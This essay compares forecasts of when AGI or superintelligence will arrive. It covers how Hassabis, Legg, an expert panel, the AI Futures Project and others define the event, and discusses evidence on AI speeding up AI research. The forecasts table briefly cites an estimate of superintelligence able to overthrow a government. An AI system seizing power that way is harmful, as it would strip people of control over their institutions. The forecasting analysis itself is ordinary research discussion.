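Two things that both grow over time can look related even when neither causes the other, so it also helps to compare countries. Three Chinese operators managed 74% of the world's mobile-network IoT connections in 2024, according to IoT Business News, but the leading AI models of 2026 come from American companies. The comparison is rough because it leaves out devices on Wi-Fi and because China has had less access to advanced chips. Still, access to chips is a more plausible explanation for who leads than the number of connected devices. IoT Analytics expects the influence to run the other way, with advances in AI increasing demand for data from devices.

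### What each forecaster is dating

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind both give dates around 2028. They are not predicting the same event.

In October 2026, Hassabis said that AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His definition is among the most demanding. In a January interview quoted by Marcus in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he required every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and added physical skill. At the time, he thought AGI was five to ten years away. By late spring, his estimate was 2030, give or take a year. His forecast moved several years closer in nine months, unless he had lowered his standard.

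Legg has been steadier. In 2024 he stood by an older forecast of even odds by 2028, and in September 2026 he was still comfortable with it, as CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* notes. In November, according to Digg, he gave a provisional 65% for "minimal AGI" before 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes this as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg would accept that minimal AGI had arrived if a system passed tests of all such tasks and teams with full access to it then found no weak point in months of searching. Full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.

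The panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute answered a more precise question. It includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a system on sale to the public that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
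- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

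The much-quoted year 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying each conditional figure by 0.8 gives the experts' overall estimates: about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

Several newer forecasts are for AI that matches or outdoes the best experts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel explains why he now expects superintelligence by 2030. His *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) summarizes a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On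 Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) includes the forecast of Christiano, a pioneer of training models with human feedback.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that does the cognitive tasks most people do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with every human cognitive ability | 2028 or 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Affordable AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
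| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same as Kokotajlo | About 20% before 2029 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | About 1 in 3 within a year |

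The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues and by Christiano assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

### How much the definitions explain

Forecasters can give the same date for AGI and still disagree, because they may mean different things by it. What Hassabis described in January, and expects in 2028 or 2029, is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. If Legg's minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, his full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. The two colleagues therefore probably differ by a few years on when the same kind of AGI will arrive.

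Definitions explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel. An AI that is better than top experts at virtually every task would easily outperform a 90th-percentile professional, so Lifland and colleagues are forecasting the harder achievement. Yet they give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of the easier one by 2039.

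The panel's extra conditions could account for some of the delay, since a company might keep its best system to itself or the system might cost too much. Legg drew a similar distinction, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). He thought AGI might come soon but that its practical deployment was "decades away" because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature. However, the panel's definition leaves out physical work, and costs fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score drops at least fivefold a year. At that rate, a system that cost 100 times as much as human labor would meet the panel's cost limit in under two years.

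Kokotajlo and Erdil forecast the same event by the same deadline, so their difference of at least 30 percentage points comes entirely from how fast they expect progress to be. Patel reports that neither considers this a huge disagreement, and both think society needs a plan either way. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, still a decade earlier than the panel's median for AGI.

The survey's timing also matters because the panel answered in April and May 2026, before the summer and autumn results on ARC-AGI-3 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some of the panel's short-range forecasts had already proved too slow. METR measures the length of software tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR had measured 3.1 hours before the survey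 closed.

A forecast from the panel's first year points in the same direction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so the event happened 14 years before the deadline. This early success is a reason to suspect that the panel's longer forecasts are also too late, at least for mathematics and software, where answers are easy to check. It does not discredit the panel, which had called the event likely.

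### Which route the forecasters expect

Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project expect AI to speed up AI research. Models already write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them. A better model can do more of this work, which helps the company build the next one sooner, and so on. Lifland and colleagues' key milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They expect this in 2027.

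They moved their forecast mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there was about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for some 80% of the acceleration. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues extended this and other trends in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on recent data from the same company, so they are not independent.

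Hassabis puts more weight on better single models. In April he said continuous learning, memory and more reliable reasoning were still missing, Tom's Guide reports. Genewein and colleagues list scaling, new methods and self-improvement alongside their organizations of agents, but all four are routes from AGI to superintelligence, not to AGI itself. In the research route, many agents may work at once, but their job is to train a better model.

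None of these dates depends on linking more devices, so they don't support the merging claim. Robots appear in the forecasts mainly as something better models will learn to control. Erdil, for example, expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed next year.

### Reasons for later dates

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside two AI companies to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Models could complete, with 80% success, research tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring clear-cut tasks, and Epoch AI also found that models do best on tasks of this kind.

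Rapid growth could close even a large gap. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimate that METR's measure doubles every four months. At that rate, the delay would be only about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that real ability is growing more slowly than the benchmark trend. At OpenAI, real ability fell further behind the trend between June and October. Five months at one company is a short record, but if the pattern continued, the early forecasts would fail.

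Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* explains the problem of diminishing returns, raised by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They find that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last, and conclude that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. Suppose that every improvement doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months. If each improvement needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two take 9 months and then about 7. If each needs three times as much, they take 18 months and then 27. AI speeds up research in both cases, but only the first case leads to an intelligence explosion.

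METR replies to part of this argument, saying it was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. Naam cites Imas and Garicano's finding that spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration, and points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Outsiders can't settle this, because METR relied on Anthropic's internal index of ability and the published version omits important evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts METR's main conclusion but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

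Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, says AGI will not come this decade. He shares Hassabis's demanding definition and agrees with his January statement that systems were "nowhere near" it. AI has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Hassabis had already said that solving a conjecture was much easier than coming up with an important new one. The proof therefore does not refute Marcus, though it makes his confidence about the rest of the decade harder to justify.

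In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that current models can't simply take over all white-collar work, partly because they lack basic abilities to learn. His forecast depends on models mastering AI research first and then solving such problems themselves. If lasting learning requires long experience in real workplaces, faster research inside a company might not produce it quickly.

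The AI Futures Project's own record is also a reason for caution. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the figure to 75%. In August, even with its most aggressive settings, the group's newer model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's November report implied. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who is more worried than most about fast progress, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

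### Who gains from an early date

Most of the people behind the failed device forecasts had something to sell. Ericsson and Cisco sold network equipment, and a marketing director at the software company SAP wrote the article that reported a trillion sensors by 2022. Janusz Bryzek, who organized a summit to promote a trillion-sensor market, was an executive at the chipmaker Fairchild. InformationWeek's *IoT Supporters Envision A Trillion-Sensor World* quotes him as saying it "could be the biggest business in the history of electronics". IEEE Spectrum reports that the researcher Janna Anderson found, in a survey of more than 1,600 experts, that people marketing the technology were more likely to make enthusiastic predictions.

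AI companies have a similar interest, since the prospect of AGI attracts investors, customers and staff. Hassabis and Legg both work for Google, though they have resisted the boldest commercial claims. Hassabis said that AGI should not become a marketing term, and when executives at Nvidia and OpenAI said that AGI had arrived, Legg called the claim premature. Hassabis acknowledges that he has another motive for urgency, which is to get governments and economists to take the technology more seriously.

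Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the earliest predicted dates. Christiano and the AI Futures Project want companies to pause or slow frontier development, which would cost those companies money. But people who campaign for a pause have their own reason to stress that time is short, and writers and podcasters on both sides attract an audience with confident predictions. The forecasts with the earliest dates also depend on a company with products to sell, because Anthropic supplied METR's data and decided which findings the public could see.
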